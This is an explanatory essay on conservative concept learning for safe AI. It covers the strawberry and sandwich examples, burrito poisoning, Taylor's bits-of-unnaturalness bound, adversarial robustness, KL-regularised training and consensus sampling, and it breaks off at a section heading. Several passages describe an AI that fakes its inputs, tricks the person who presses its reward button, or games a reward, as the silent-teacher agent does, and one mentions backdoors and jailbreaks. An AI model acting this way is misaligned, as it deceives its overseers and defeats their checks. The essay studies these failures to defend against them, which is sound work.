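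Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, illustrates the problem with a teacher who holds a strawberry up to a webcam, which sends the AI a pattern of pixels. The teacher's label means that a strawberry caused the pixels, but a rule about the pixels themselves fits every label just as well. An AI that learned the pixel rule could reach its goal by putting a picture in front of the webcam. A single pair of examples, a real strawberry and a wax copy that produce the same pixels but have different labels, would eliminate every such rule. But the teacher has to know which one is wax, so labels can only rule out tricks the teacher can detect.

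Adding a human judge doesn't remove the difficulty. In Arbital's *Environmental goals*, the AI's job is to put one apricot on a plate, and an observer presses a button to reward it. The button press reaches the AI as one more signal, which it could also get by fooling the observer.

Yudkowsky suggests testing a solution on an AI that has a model of what causes what, can form concepts about any part of that model (including its raw inputs), and has some way of faking its inputs or the objects. The solution passes if the AI pursues the real thing anyway. If the AI couldn't fake anything, one pursuing strawberries would behave the same as one pursuing strawberry pixels.

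### The sandwich example

Taylor and colleagues sketch how an AI might learn a goal about objects. The task is to put a sandwich in a room. The AI has a camera and a scale, and a person presses a button when there is food.

The AI's model describes the world in far too much detail to compare one state with another directly. The trainers therefore pick a state G in which there is certainly a sandwich, perhaps by placing one in the room while the AI watches. A function φ (phi) reduces each state S to a short list of numbers, and the AI scores the state by how close its list is to the list for G:

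U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. If φ produces two numbers, and a state differs from G by 3 in one and 4 in the other, the distance is 5 and the score is −25. The best possible score is zero. Anything that φ leaves out has no effect on the score, so the choice of φ decides what the AI will count as a sandwich. Taylor and colleagues test the idea on three states:

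| State | What the AI has done | Camera and scale now | If the AI moves the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Put a real sandwich in the room | Sandwich | Sandwich |
| B | Set up a printed picture and a rock of the right weight, and tricked the person into pressing the button | Sandwich | Paper |
| C | Plugged its inputs into a simulation | Sandwich | Sandwich |

A and B look the same now but lead to different observations later. Taylor and colleagues propose choosing φ so that a simple function of φ(S) predicts what the AI would observe after any future action. Such a φ has to record whether the sandwich is real, because that affects what the AI would see from another angle.

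This choice of φ fails for state C. The simulation can respond to every action exactly as a real room would, so A and C lead to the same observations forever. A φ built only for prediction therefore need not distinguish them.

The proposed repair relies on the state just before the simulation starts, when the AI could still back out and look at the empty table. Because that state leads to different observations than A does, φ should place it far from A, say 10 units away. The repair also requires φ to consist of slowly changing features that move by at most 1 unit per step. Switching on the simulation takes one step, so C must stay within 1 unit of the earlier state and therefore at least 9 units from A. If A is at the same point as G, the real sandwich scores 0 and the simulation scores −81 or worse.

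Requiring φ to change slowly doesn't limit how far it can eventually move. Making a real sandwich also takes the room from "no sandwich" to "sandwich", so φ must be able to cover those 10 units over ten steps or more. An AI that gradually replaced its inputs with simulated ones might move φ the same distance. Taylor and colleagues call for more theory and experiments. They also doubt that an AI would build a virtual world when making a sandwich is easier, but the incentive to do so grows as the real task gets harder.

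### Close to a burrito in what way?

Drawing the boundary around objects instead of images still requires a way to describe the objects. A narrow rule accepts things that are close to the examples, and which things count as close depends on the description.

Suppose the AI describes burritos by the mass of each substance in them. Two good 300-gram burritos can easily differ by 20 grams of rice, while a lethal dose of botulinum toxin weighs well under a milligram. A poisoned copy of a training burrito is therefore thousands of times closer to the original than a second good burrito. A rule that accepts everything within some distance of the examples will accept the poisoned copy if it accepts the second good burrito.

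Describing objects in more detail makes the problem worse. A commenter on *Learning a concept using only positive examples* considers burritos described atom by atom, and takes all the configurations that are closer to one training burrito than to any other. The vast majority would be toxic, and some would contain self-replicating robots, because edible food occupies only a tiny, irregularly shaped part of the space of configurations.

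Negative examples don't fix this. A commenter on *Communicating concepts in value learning* imagines trainers who show an AI millions of acceptable burritos and millions of other objects, then ask for something more like the first group than the second. A burrito with a microscopic self-replicating robot inside would qualify. No example in either group contains such a robot, so the robot doesn't make the burrito more like the second group, and the burrito otherwise matches the first. All the examples come from the small range of things that people and nature have built, but the AI can build things far outside that range.

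Perhaps the AI could prefer burritos that take little information to describe, given some good recipes, since a fancy burrito seems much simpler than one full of tiny machines. A reply on *Learning a concept using only positive examples* explains that this fails because nearly all the information in a physical burrito concerns the random jostling of its molecules. The burritos with the least information would therefore be small, cold and crystalline. Freezing 300 grams of water removes about 4 × 10²⁵ bits, so even a billion-bit blueprint for a robot would make no noticeable difference. The reply suggests instead measuring how much an AI alters the recipe, which ignores the jostling.

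The post describes a related flaw in a learner that searches for a simple set of good burritos and treats the examples as random draws from it. Molecules can be arranged in far fewer ways in a cold crystal than in a warm meal, so adding the frozen burritos hardly enlarges the set. Under the size principle, the learner therefore has almost no reason to leave them out.

The AI needs a description in which poisoned burritos are far from good ones. A commenter on *Communicating concepts in value learning* hopes that a system might learn useful features from unlabelled data. The commenter wonders whether even a superintelligence would learn a feature for "safe for humans" from a million detailed scans of burritos, and answers "maybe", but would have more trust in a system that also sees what happens when people eat them.

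That caution seems right. A system that learns features keeps the ones that help it describe how the scans differ. If none of the burritos contains poison, a "poisonous" feature has the same value in all million scans and doesn't help. A very capable learner might still infer something about poison indirectly, since the salt and the cooking give hints about the bodies that eat burritos. Records of meals and illnesses would be much more direct evidence. With those records, a single feature such as "harms the person who eats it" helps to predict the effects of many different poisons. It also gives the learner a short way to exclude them, which a description by ingredients lacks.

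This is the same idea as choosing φ to predict future observations, with "somebody eats it" among the possible actions. But burritos also affect people's weight, mood and breath, and prediction alone doesn't determine which of those effects should count.

### Does the right similarity depend on human values?

People group things according to what they want. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023) observe in *States as goal-directed concepts* that hungry people tend to sort objects by whether they are edible, while cold people may sort the same objects by whether they can produce heat. If similarity depends on goals, an AI can't learn which burritos are alike before it learns what people want from them.

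A discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a post about extending human concepts to unfamiliar cases, includes the example of a robot surgeon that turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Many of the molecules in living things have left-handed and right-handed forms, and the mirrored dog starves because it can't digest the forms in ordinary food. An owner who didn't know about the mirroring would be baffled, and even an autopsy would find healthy organs. Moving or rotating the dog is also a simple geometric change, but it does no harm, and nobody would mind if a diamond were mirrored. The argument is that a system can only tell which changes matter if it knows what people value in dogs and in diamonds.

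The comparison with the diamond is weaker than it seems. Reflecting a diamond changes almost nothing except its cut, because its crystal structure is its own mirror image, whereas a reflected dog can no longer live on its food. A learner that describes things by their consequences could notice that difference without knowing anybody's values. A stronger example would be a family diamond replaced with an exact copy. A jeweller might not care while the heirs might care very much, and measuring the stone would not settle who was right.

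Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, states the general argument in *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*. He is responding to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) about AI systems that predict the results of plans. A predictor could show people a future that looks good but is bad. ARC hopes to train a system that truthfully answers factual questions about a plan, such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", and leave people to judge the plan by their own values. Miles argues that a training set of purely factual questions can't extend human concepts to situations far outside it. In a strange enough situation, people revise their concepts in ways that depend on their values, which the training set deliberately leaves out. Even perfect knowledge of people's current concepts wouldn't reveal the revised ones.

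*Implications of automated ontology identification* gives the example of a paragliding event whose organisers divided pilots into licensed and unlicensed. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. The facts allowed more than one sensible way to fit this pilot into the scheme, and the organisers chose according to their goals.

A cautious AI might refuse to extend a concept beyond familiar cases. The post argues that this also takes knowledge of values, because the AI has to recognise which situations would make people revise their concepts. Its authors looked for a formal proof that no system could automatically extend concepts from a narrow set of examples and guarantee safety, but didn't find one.

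One commenter makes what seems to be the best reply on behalf of conservative concepts, which is that a concept doesn't have to cover every case. If a plan would take a diamond apart and rebuild it molecule by molecule, the system can classify the result as ambiguous, and a planner can choose another future in which the diamond plainly stays in the vault. Similarly, a burrito-maker only has to find one clear case of a burrito, so it never has to decide whether a mirror-image burrito counts. But it still has to recognize that the mirror-image burrito isn't a clear case, which again depends on having a description that includes the difference.

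### Do capable learners arrive at human concepts anyway?

Miles's argument assumes that the training data contains no information about values. But language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, which is full of such information. If a model's similarity judgments turn out to be close to people's, engineers could use those judgments without having to specify a measure of similarity themselves.

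There is evidence that human and AI concepts of objects overlap considerably. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes work by Du and colleagues that used 4.7 million judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out, drawn from a set of 1,854 objects. Judgements from people and from two AI models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, each produced a map with 66 dimensions. The models' dimensions had recognisable meanings, such as "animal-related", and their maps strongly resembled the human one.

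Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, ran a broader comparison of 77 open models. They asked each model about 35,000 times which of two things was more like a third, using 128 everyday objects such as a lion, a banjo and a car. From the answers they built a map of the objects for each model and measured how well it matched a map made from human judgements. Larger models matched better (size and match correlated at 0.45), but size had little effect once the analysis accounted for other features. Training a model to follow instructions was the strongest predictor of a good match.

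In these results, smarter models did not consistently have more humanlike concepts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched people less well than some open models with much lower scores on standard tests, while fastText, a far smaller system that represents each word by a fixed list of numbers, did notably well. The match was also worse for food and animals than for furniture and containers. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that models came fairly close to people's ratings of individual sentences but matched people's pattern of similarities among the sentences much less well. For sarcastic sentences, the correlation between the Llama model's pattern and the human one was almost zero (0.007).

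Other research compares models with one another. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared model of reality, even when some train on images and others on text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some common measures of similarity rise with a network's size even when the representations being compared are unrelated. Wider networks get higher scores by chance, and deeper ones offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between the two networks' inputs and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still placed the same items near each other, but the distances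 between items no longer matched.

The dispute is still open. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that studies reach opposite conclusions partly because some use much stricter tests than others. They also trace part of the disappearance to the correction. For the LLaMA-1 models, the correction turned a rising trend with size (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). But when they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching pair, the trend in language-model size kept its direction. They conclude that convergence in overall structure remains possible but unproven.

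A conservative boundary such as "accept anything within this distance of a good burrito" needs the distances to be right. Agreement about neighbours isn't enough, because the nearest neighbours of the burrito with the robot inside are all good burritos. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that similar internal structures in two networks don't show that the networks represent the same thing. Two networks could agree perfectly while both have a feature for "sandwich or convincing picture of a sandwich".

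In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) report the most direct test of whether judging similarity as people do helps an AI learn values. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office", and had people rate how moral each one was. They then built simple learning agents, each with a fixed table of how similar every pair of actions was. The tables came from about twenty language models. After a penalty for stealing candy, for example, an agent would lower its estimates for the actions its table listed as similar.

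Each agent had 1,000 turns to choose among 25 of the actions and learn from the resulting scores, then had to choose among the other 25 without further feedback. Agents whose tables were closer to human similarity judgements chose better actions and made fewer immoral choices, both while learning and on the new actions. The result held for nearly all of the ten kinds of value that Wynn and colleagues tried, including honesty and fairness. The exception was task difficulty, where a human-like table gave no significant advantage on new actions. Human-like tables also aren't better for every kind of reward. In a control experiment that rewarded agents for the length of the description, a table of text lengths worked better than human similarity judgements.

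A description that is only partly human-like may be worse than none. When Wynn and colleagues corrupted the table in simulations, agents below a certain level of agreement did worse than a learner that ignored similarity. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) likewise found a U-shaped relationship between models' similarity to people and their ability to learn from few examples, with high- and low-similarity models outperforming those in the middle.

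These findings are a partial answer to Miles. People's judgements about which actions are alike presumably already reflect their morals, so an agent that starts with those judgements starts with some information about values. This fits his claim that the right measure of similarity depends on values, but it also suggests that an AI can learn much of that measure from human data. It is much less certain how well this measure would apply to unfamiliar cases. Wynn and colleagues used 50 mostly everyday actions and ratings from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and Studdiford and colleagues used familiar objects. An AI that searches for the cheapest acceptable burrito may find something unlike anything in either study.

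### Restricting how the AI makes things

Arbital's conservative planning applies the boundary to the method of making a burrito as well as to the burrito itself. All else being equal, the AI would buy ingredients from a shop and cook them rather than build nanomachinery to assemble a burrito, because that is closer to how people usually make burritos and to plans they have approved before. In another Arbital example, an AI watches human players run around in a video game and then has to move a box across a room. A conservative planner carries the box along the ground, even if it can fly.

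Restricting how the AI makes burritos can protect against dangers that its description of burritos leaves out. An ordinary kitchen doesn't produce mirror-image molecules or self-replicating robots, even if the AI has no concept of either. Burritos made there share even unmeasured properties with the examples because a similar process made them. The kitchen can still produce undercooked chicken, so the result still needs to be checked.

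The two kinds of caution can also conflict. An exact copy of a training burrito is as close to the examples as possible, but making one would require nanotechnology, as a commenter on *Learning a concept using only positive examples* points out. The commenter adds that the trainers can't just forbid nanotechnology, because they would have to define it without examples, and the AI might find similar methods they had never thought of.

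Plans need a measure of similarity too. Buying flour is ordinary, but buying all the flour in a city is not, even though it is the same step on a larger scale. A series of ordinary purchases can also add up to something nobody has done before. Usual methods can be bad ones as well. In Arbital's example, the AI whose goal is smiling faces might, if it planned conservatively, give people heroin instead of inventing a new drug. That is closer to what the designers wanted than a galaxy of molecular smileys, but Arbital doesn't call it a solution.

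An unusual method, such as using a nanomachine to make the burrito, might have fewer side effects than any other plan. Arbital suggests that the AI could then flag the unusual step and ask the user to check it before going ahead. Designers could therefore pose the problem in two ways, by having the AI look for plans with few or no unusual steps or by letting it plan freely and report the unusual ones. Flagging could also catch failures elsewhere in the system. If a loophole in another safety measure allowed a plan to turn all available matter into pink cars, the AI would flag "take apart the stars for more material" as unusual and wouldn't carry it out automatically.

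The user has to understand a flagged step well enough to judge it, and is unlikely to check carefully if there are too many flags. If the system wrongly flags 1% of ordinary steps, a 200-step plan produces two false alarms on average. A powerful search may also find a dangerous plan in which no step looks unusual. Arbital's tentative answer is to treat a plan as exceptional if it is the only conservative-looking one with some further property that the search was selecting for, such as an extremely low cost. But every burrito the AI plans to make is special in at least one way, because the AI planned it.

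## Is it safe to make only things that resemble the examples?

A concept boundary either accepts or rejects each thing. Jessica Taylor, first author of the 2016 list of research topics, had earlier suggested measuring how far an AI's products depart from the examples and using that measurement to limit the harm they can do. Her method, described in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, needs no negative examples.

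It describes a hypothetical nanofactory that prints burritos atom by atom. The AI has files recording the exact arrangement of atoms in some burritos people made, and from these it learns a probability distribution b over all possible arrangements. If b is accurate, printing a random draw from it should be about as safe as asking the same cooks for another burrito.

But the nanofactory may be unable to print most of those burritos. The AI could restrict b to the feasible set, the things the nanofactory can print, and scale up the remaining probabilities until they sum to one, giving an output distribution f. Taylor warns that this may be dangerous. She assumes that the AI learns b by a variant of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that covers every computable hypothesis, gives more weight to shorter ones and never assigns any arrangement a probability of exactly zero. If every feasible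 burrito contains a hostile nanomachine, each still has a minute probability under b. After scaling, those probabilities sum to one, so the AI is certain to print one of these burritos.

### Bits of unnaturalness

Taylor's measure detects this. Take the burrito whose probability rises most between b and f, and count the rise in bits:

k = log₂ of the largest value of f(x)/b(x), over all burritos x

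If a natural burrito has probability P of being feasible, scaling up makes each feasible burrito 1/P times as likely, so k = −log₂ P.

The guarantee takes two lines to derive. By the definition of k, f(x) ≤ 2ᵏ × b(x) for every burrito. Let c(x) be the harm that burrito x does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding over all burritos gives

expected cost under f ≤ 2ᵏ × expected cost under b

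The same bound works for the chance of any particular disaster. Suppose one natural burrito in a million is poisonous:

| Share of natural burritos the AI can print | Bits (k) | Factor (2ᵏ) | Highest possible chance of poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1 | 2 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One in a million | 19.9 | 1,000,000 | 100% |

The bound gives no protection in the last row, which is correct because the printable burritos might be exactly the poisonous ones. The AI can calculate k before it prints anything and refuse if k is too high.

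The bound also limits how much searching for a better design can raise the risk. In the earlier example, the ten cheapest of 10,000 burrito designs are bad. An AI that picks at random from the cheapest 1% chooses among 100 designs, including all ten bad ones, so its risk is 10%. That is 100 times the 0.1% risk of picking at random from all 10,000, which is the largest increase that 6.6 bits allow. A system that picks at random from the best few per cent is called a quantilizer. Comparing 100 random designs and keeping the cheapest also uses at most 6.6 bits, because it can't make any design more than 100 times as likely to be chosen.

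A commenter on the post objects that the guarantee limits harm but not lost benefit. If most of the value of natural burritos came from the best half, an output distribution with one bit of unnaturalness could leave out that half.

### Taylor's own objections

A harmless new feature can make a product score as highly unnatural. Suppose a new tortilla press leaves a grid pattern that only one natural burrito in a billion has. Every burrito from that press then has about 30 bits of unnaturalness, and the bound allows for a billionfold rise in harm because of the pattern alone. Any new way of making burritos produces things that the old ways rarely did, so a strict limit could leave the AI unable to make anything. Taylor saw no clear way to decide which departures are safe. Adding training examples may not help, because it can raise the score of a product that hasn't changed, even though trainers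 usually add examples to allow more variety. She suggested raising the permitted number of bits as the training set grows.

Her next objection concerns butterfly effects. Making one burrito could change the course of history, for better or worse. Suppose half of all natural burritos eventually lead to harm worth 1,000 units and the other half to an equal benefit. The harm and benefit cancel out on average, but the bound counts only the harm, which averages 500. An AI that could tell the two halves apart and printed only the harmful kind would use one bit. Its expected harm would be 1,000, just within the limit of 2 × 500. The guarantee would hold even though the average net result fell from zero to −1,000. The risk therefore depends on whether the AI can predict such distant effects, and Taylor hoped for a way to limit how far its computations could exploit them. Another commenter proposed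 comparing the AI's forecasts of the future with and without each burrito. If only a few burritos changed the forecast much, the AI could avoid those.

The remaining problem, which Taylor calls a bigger one, is that bits add up across burritos. If the AI prints ten burritos independently at 6.6 bits each, the batch has 66 bits, a factor of 10²⁰. For ordinary food poisoning, this factor overstates the danger, because the expected number of poisoned burritos only grows tenfold. But some harms depend on the batch as a whole. Enough burritos would reveal most of the distribution f, and f itself could contain a dangerous message that no single burrito shows. Taylor tentatively suggests limiting the unnaturalness of the process that produced f as well as that of each burrito.

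### The radioactive burrito

All of this measures distance from b, so accidental features of the examples affect the result. *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* (Armstrong, 2017) gives a deliberately contrived case in which a distant gamma-ray burst raises the level of carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, throughout the food chain. Every example burrito has the raised level, so the AI learns it as a feature of burritos. The radiation has faded by the time the AI starts cooking, so no burrito it can make from ordinary ingredients fits b, and the measured unnaturalness is infinite.

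The designers might respond by giving the AI more options. Armstrong adds that the examples came wrapped in tin foil and that bits of foil sometimes got into the food, so b allows for some metal. The AI can now fill its burritos with tiny machines that filter out ordinary carbon-12 atoms. This restores the expected proportion of carbon-14, so adding the machines lowers the burritos' measured unnaturalness.

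Taylor replied by asking whether such burritos would be very unnatural, since natural ones contain no nanomachines. Armstrong agreed, but argued that b only makes them unlikely but rules out every normal burrito. He added that maybe he should have chosen a better example.

Suppose b gives ordinary low-radiation burritos a total probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰ and ones with nanomachines 2⁻¹⁵⁰. Adding nanomachines to the options then lowers the score from 200 bits to about 150, as Armstrong says. An AI with a limit of 20 bits would refuse to make either kind, which supports Taylor. The danger is that designers might get tired of refusals and raise the limit to 150 bits. The AI would then print the nanomachine version almost every time, because b favours it by 2⁵⁰ to 1. The same problem could arise with a preservative that every example contained but shops no longer sell. A cook would leave it out, but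 an AI that has to match the examples has a reason to synthesise it.

### Searching inside the boundary

Randomly sampling instances of a concept is a weak way to use it. A user who wants the cheapest or tastiest burrito needs the AI to search, and Arbital says that even a simple and conservative concept may contain some dangerous instances that a strong enough search would find. If safety depends on the concept's boundary, that boundary must exclude every dangerous instance.

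Image classifiers offer the best-studied evidence on this question. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a neural network misclassify it. Taylor and colleagues point out that an AI has the same weakness if it produces whatever its classifier most confidently labels a screwdriver. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which engineers search for such inputs and teach the network their correct labels. A commenter on Arbital suggested that this might produce more conservative concepts, but Taylor and colleagues thought in 2016 that it didn't yet solve the problem. People find many of the strange examples hard to label, and a network trained on some of them still misclassifies others.

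A decade later the defence works better but still leaves large gaps. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys 186 defended models. In the most common test, the attacker may change each colour value in a small photograph by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, and the network must choose among ten classes. The most robust of the 98 models in that test labels 93.6% of untouched photographs correctly and 75.3% of attacked ones. The best undefended model labels 99.5% of untouched photographs correctly. Larger models and training sets help, but *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work estimating that accuracy on attacked photographs levels off near 90%, partly because some of the altered pictures also fool people.

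Earlier tests of such defences were often too easy. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that Croce and Hein tested more than 50 defended models with a stronger set of attacks, called AutoAttack, and found that most of the original figures were over 10 points too high. Bunzel's figures for attacked photographs come from AutoAttack, so they don't have this fault, but the 75.3% covers only one kind of change to a photograph. Another test tried nine kinds of attack on 16 models, and accuracy under the worst attack fell below random guessing. That result is closer to the burrito-maker's situation, because an AI that designs things isn't limited to small changes to a real photograph, as the attacker in the standard test is.

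In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise rather than a photograph and adjusted it until a network classified it as, for example, a cat with over 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and estimated the number of dimensions, or independent directions, in which the resulting images varied. Each image has 3,072 colour values, and by one measure the accepted images varied in about 3,060 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. A second measure gave at least 500, compared with about 20. CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, accepted as wide a set of images for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters.

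The first measure partly reflects the noise that the search started from. But a concept that accepts nearly any noise after some adjustment is about as far from conservative as possible. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones accepted narrower sets, which supports the idea that narrower concepts are more resistant to search. Even the most robust networks, though, accepted far wider sets than humans did.

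Arbital's idea of rejecting whatever is exceptional among the accepted things might protect a boundary that has holes, but an AI that applies it strictly will end up rejecting every design. If the AI rejects the cheapest of the 10,000 designs for being the cheapest, the second cheapest takes its place, and the AI must reject that one too. After ten rounds it has removed all the bad designs, but it has no reason to stop there and continues until none are left. Choosing at random from the cheapest 1% avoids this regress because the search no longer singles out one design. This still leaves a 10% risk of choosing a bad design, so the user has to decide how much search the savings are worth.

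### Cautious search in engineering

Engineers face a practical version of the problem when they design proteins or robots from records of past experiments. They train a network to predict how well a design will perform, then search for the design with the highest predicted performance. The search tends to find designs that the network overrates.

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, make the network deliberately pessimistic about the designs that a search would find. At each step of training, they start from known designs and adjust them 50 times in whatever direction raises the predicted score fastest. Training then minimises

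½ × squared error on known designs + α × (average prediction for the designs found − average prediction for known designs)

The second part lowers the predicted scores of the designs the search finds, and α sets how strongly it does so. Under several assumptions, a large enough α ensures that the average predicted score of those designs is no higher than their average true score.

Trabucco and colleagues tried the method on seven tasks, including the design of superconducting materials, a fluorescent protein, the bodies of two walking robots and the 5,126 settings of a controller for a hopping robot. On a scale that combines all seven, it scored 0.985, the next best method scored 0.852, and an ordinary search against a single network scored 0.750. For one of the robot bodies, the ordinary search scored 0.293, below the 0.565 of the best design in the data. The cautious method was the only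 one to beat the best design in the data on every task, though it came slightly behind several others at designing a short piece of DNA. Its scores also held steady when the search ran longer.

Those scores are for the best of each method's 128 designs, chosen after testing them all. That works for an engineer who can discard the other 127, but not for someone who would have to eat each burrito to test it. The pessimism also applies only to designs that the search could reach during training, so a much stronger search may find designs that are still overrated.

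Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, use two kinds of caution at once. A diffusion model generates a picture or a DNA sequence by gradually removing noise. Uehara and colleagues adjust such a model towards higher scores, so that ideally it generates each design x with a probability proportional to

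p(x) × exp((r(x) − g(x))/α)

Here p is the original model's distribution, r the predicted score, g the uncertainty in that prediction, and α the strength of the pull back towards p. The pull towards p keeps designs valid, meaning that they look like real DNA or real photographs. The g term penalises designs of a kind that nobody has scored, even if they are valid. For a burrito-maker, p would keep the product burrito-like, and g would discourage fillings that nobody had tasted.

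This formula also limits the bits of unnaturalness. If r and g both lie between 0 and 1, no design can become more than e^(2/α) times as likely as before. With α = 0.5, the limit is a factor of about 55, or 5.8 bits.

Uehara and colleagues hid the most active 5% of the sequences from the learner in the DNA test, and the top 40% in a similar RNA test. In both, the cautious versions generated better sequences than the same training without the g term. In a third test, they adjusted an image generator to produce more attractive pictures of things such as cats and dogs. Without g, the predicted score rose quickly, but the pictures no longer reliably stayed close to what the original model produced. The cautious version did better on a measure that gave no credit if the requested object was missing. In the DNA and RNA tests, another neural network supplied the "true" scores. The researchers checked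 these scores a limited number of times to choose settings such as the strength of the caution, which a user with no way to test burritos couldn't do.

### Staying close to an imitator

Companies that train language models already use a form of Taylor's idea. They reward a model for good answers and penalise it for moving away from a base model that has learned to predict human text. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log f(x)/b(x) over the new model's outputs. Taylor uses the maximum instead. The average can stay small even when one output is very unnatural. Suppose the base model gives some output a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the new model gives it 1%. The KL divergence can be as low as 0.9 bits, while the bits of unnaturalness come to 93.

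*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system can stay close to an imitator of people and still behave unlike those people. A careful imitator hasn't seen people in every situation, so it has to assign some probability to strange behaviour they would never show. A system trained for reward can find that behaviour and amplify it.

Their proof uses the same idealised learner that Taylor assumed. It takes any hypothesis about how the people behave and adds a clause, such as "until the first order for a burrito on a boat, after which they do whatever earns the most reward". The two hypotheses make identical predictions until such an order arrives, so no amount of earlier data favours one over the other. The altered hypothesis is only slightly longer, so if the clause takes 30 bits to write, the learner has to give it at least one-billionth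 of the original's weight. The AI can therefore wait for such an order and then pursue reward without limit, with a one-time penalty of about 30 bits.

More training data hardly helps. It uses up the simplest events that haven't happened yet, but the complexity of the simplest one remaining grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Taylor's stricter measure doesn't help either, because the imitator itself gives the whole reward-seeking plan a probability of about one in a billion, and no step of the plan can raise the ratio above that. Her inequality still holds, but it is wrong to assume that b is as safe as the people it came from.

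Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, and the agent, built on a second copy, played a teacher. The agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded, and it had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The agent learned to say nothing. An empty turn from the teacher tended to produce an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget to start the silence and almost none to continue it. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the unmodified model over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

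Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who is apologising for being a bother. The agent had therefore probably moved further from real teachers than its budget suggested. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. The proof relies on behaviour being simple because it earns the most reward, but silence is simple for other reasons. The teacher's rudeness was also far less serious than a catastrophe.

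They recommend a more pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps the most plausible hypotheses about the people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. With three hypotheses about what a cook adds next, this might look as follows:

| Next ingredient | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
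|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 50% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Beans | 50% | 55% | 40% | 40% |
| Unknown powder | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The last column sums to 80%, and the imitator asks a person in the remaining 20% of cases. If one of the three hypotheses is correct, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the cook does. If an AI's KL divergence from the imitator stays within some limit, its divergence from the cook therefore stays within the same limit. The imitator also can't keep asking at a steady rate forever, because the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum.

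The guarantee depends on realisability, the assumption that the correct hypothesis is among those the learner considers. When Cohen and colleagues wrote, nobody had a practical way to compute such an imitator, so they reported no experiments on it. They were wary of approximating it with a few separately trained networks, which might all miss the same possibility.

### Making only what several models would make

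In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) use a handful of models and prove a bound much like Taylor's. Their algorithm picks one of the models at random, draws an output from it and computes the probability each model gives that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them, where s is the number of models the user expects to be safe. If it has accepted no output after R rounds of this, it abstains.

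Suppose there are three models and the user expects two to be safe. If the models give an output probabilities of 1%, 1.1% and 1.2%, it passes about 95% of the time. If a malicious model gives an output a probability of 20% and the other two give it 0.01% each, it passes about 0.15% of the time. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. With R = 10 and safe models that produce an unsafe output once in a million times, the risk is at most 1 in 100,000. This bound holds for every possible set of unsafe outputs, so the user doesn't need to define "unsafe" or know which models are safe.

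Caution again makes the system less useful. When R is 10, the algorithm abstains on about one in a thousand requests if half of all rounds end in acceptance, but on 90% of requests if only 1% do. Kalai and colleagues warn that the outputs of even harmless language models may overlap very little. Leaks also add up, as in Taylor's batch of burritos. One answer can reveal at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a hidden message, or about 3.5 bits when R is 10, so a hundred answers could reveal about 350. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by identifying models that seem unsafe for a particular task and excluding them from the vote.

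Agreement between models is reassuring only when they would make different mistakes. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against a backdoor planted in one model than against jailbreaks, since the same jailbreak often gets past the safety training of many models. Ambiguous examples are also a shared weakness, because three models that learned from the same five burritos could all agree on a rule that allows poison.

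## How can a learner tell that its examples fit several concepts?

A learner is less likely to settle on a wrong rule if it keeps every rule that fits the examples instead of picking one. Learning theorists call this set of rules the version space. If the learner considers only "red fruit", "red object" and "fruit", all three are in the version space after the strawberry, the apple, the cherry and the carrot. The learner can detect an ambiguity by finding a new case that the remaining rules classify differently. A label for that case then eliminates every rule that misclassifies it.

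### Halving the candidates

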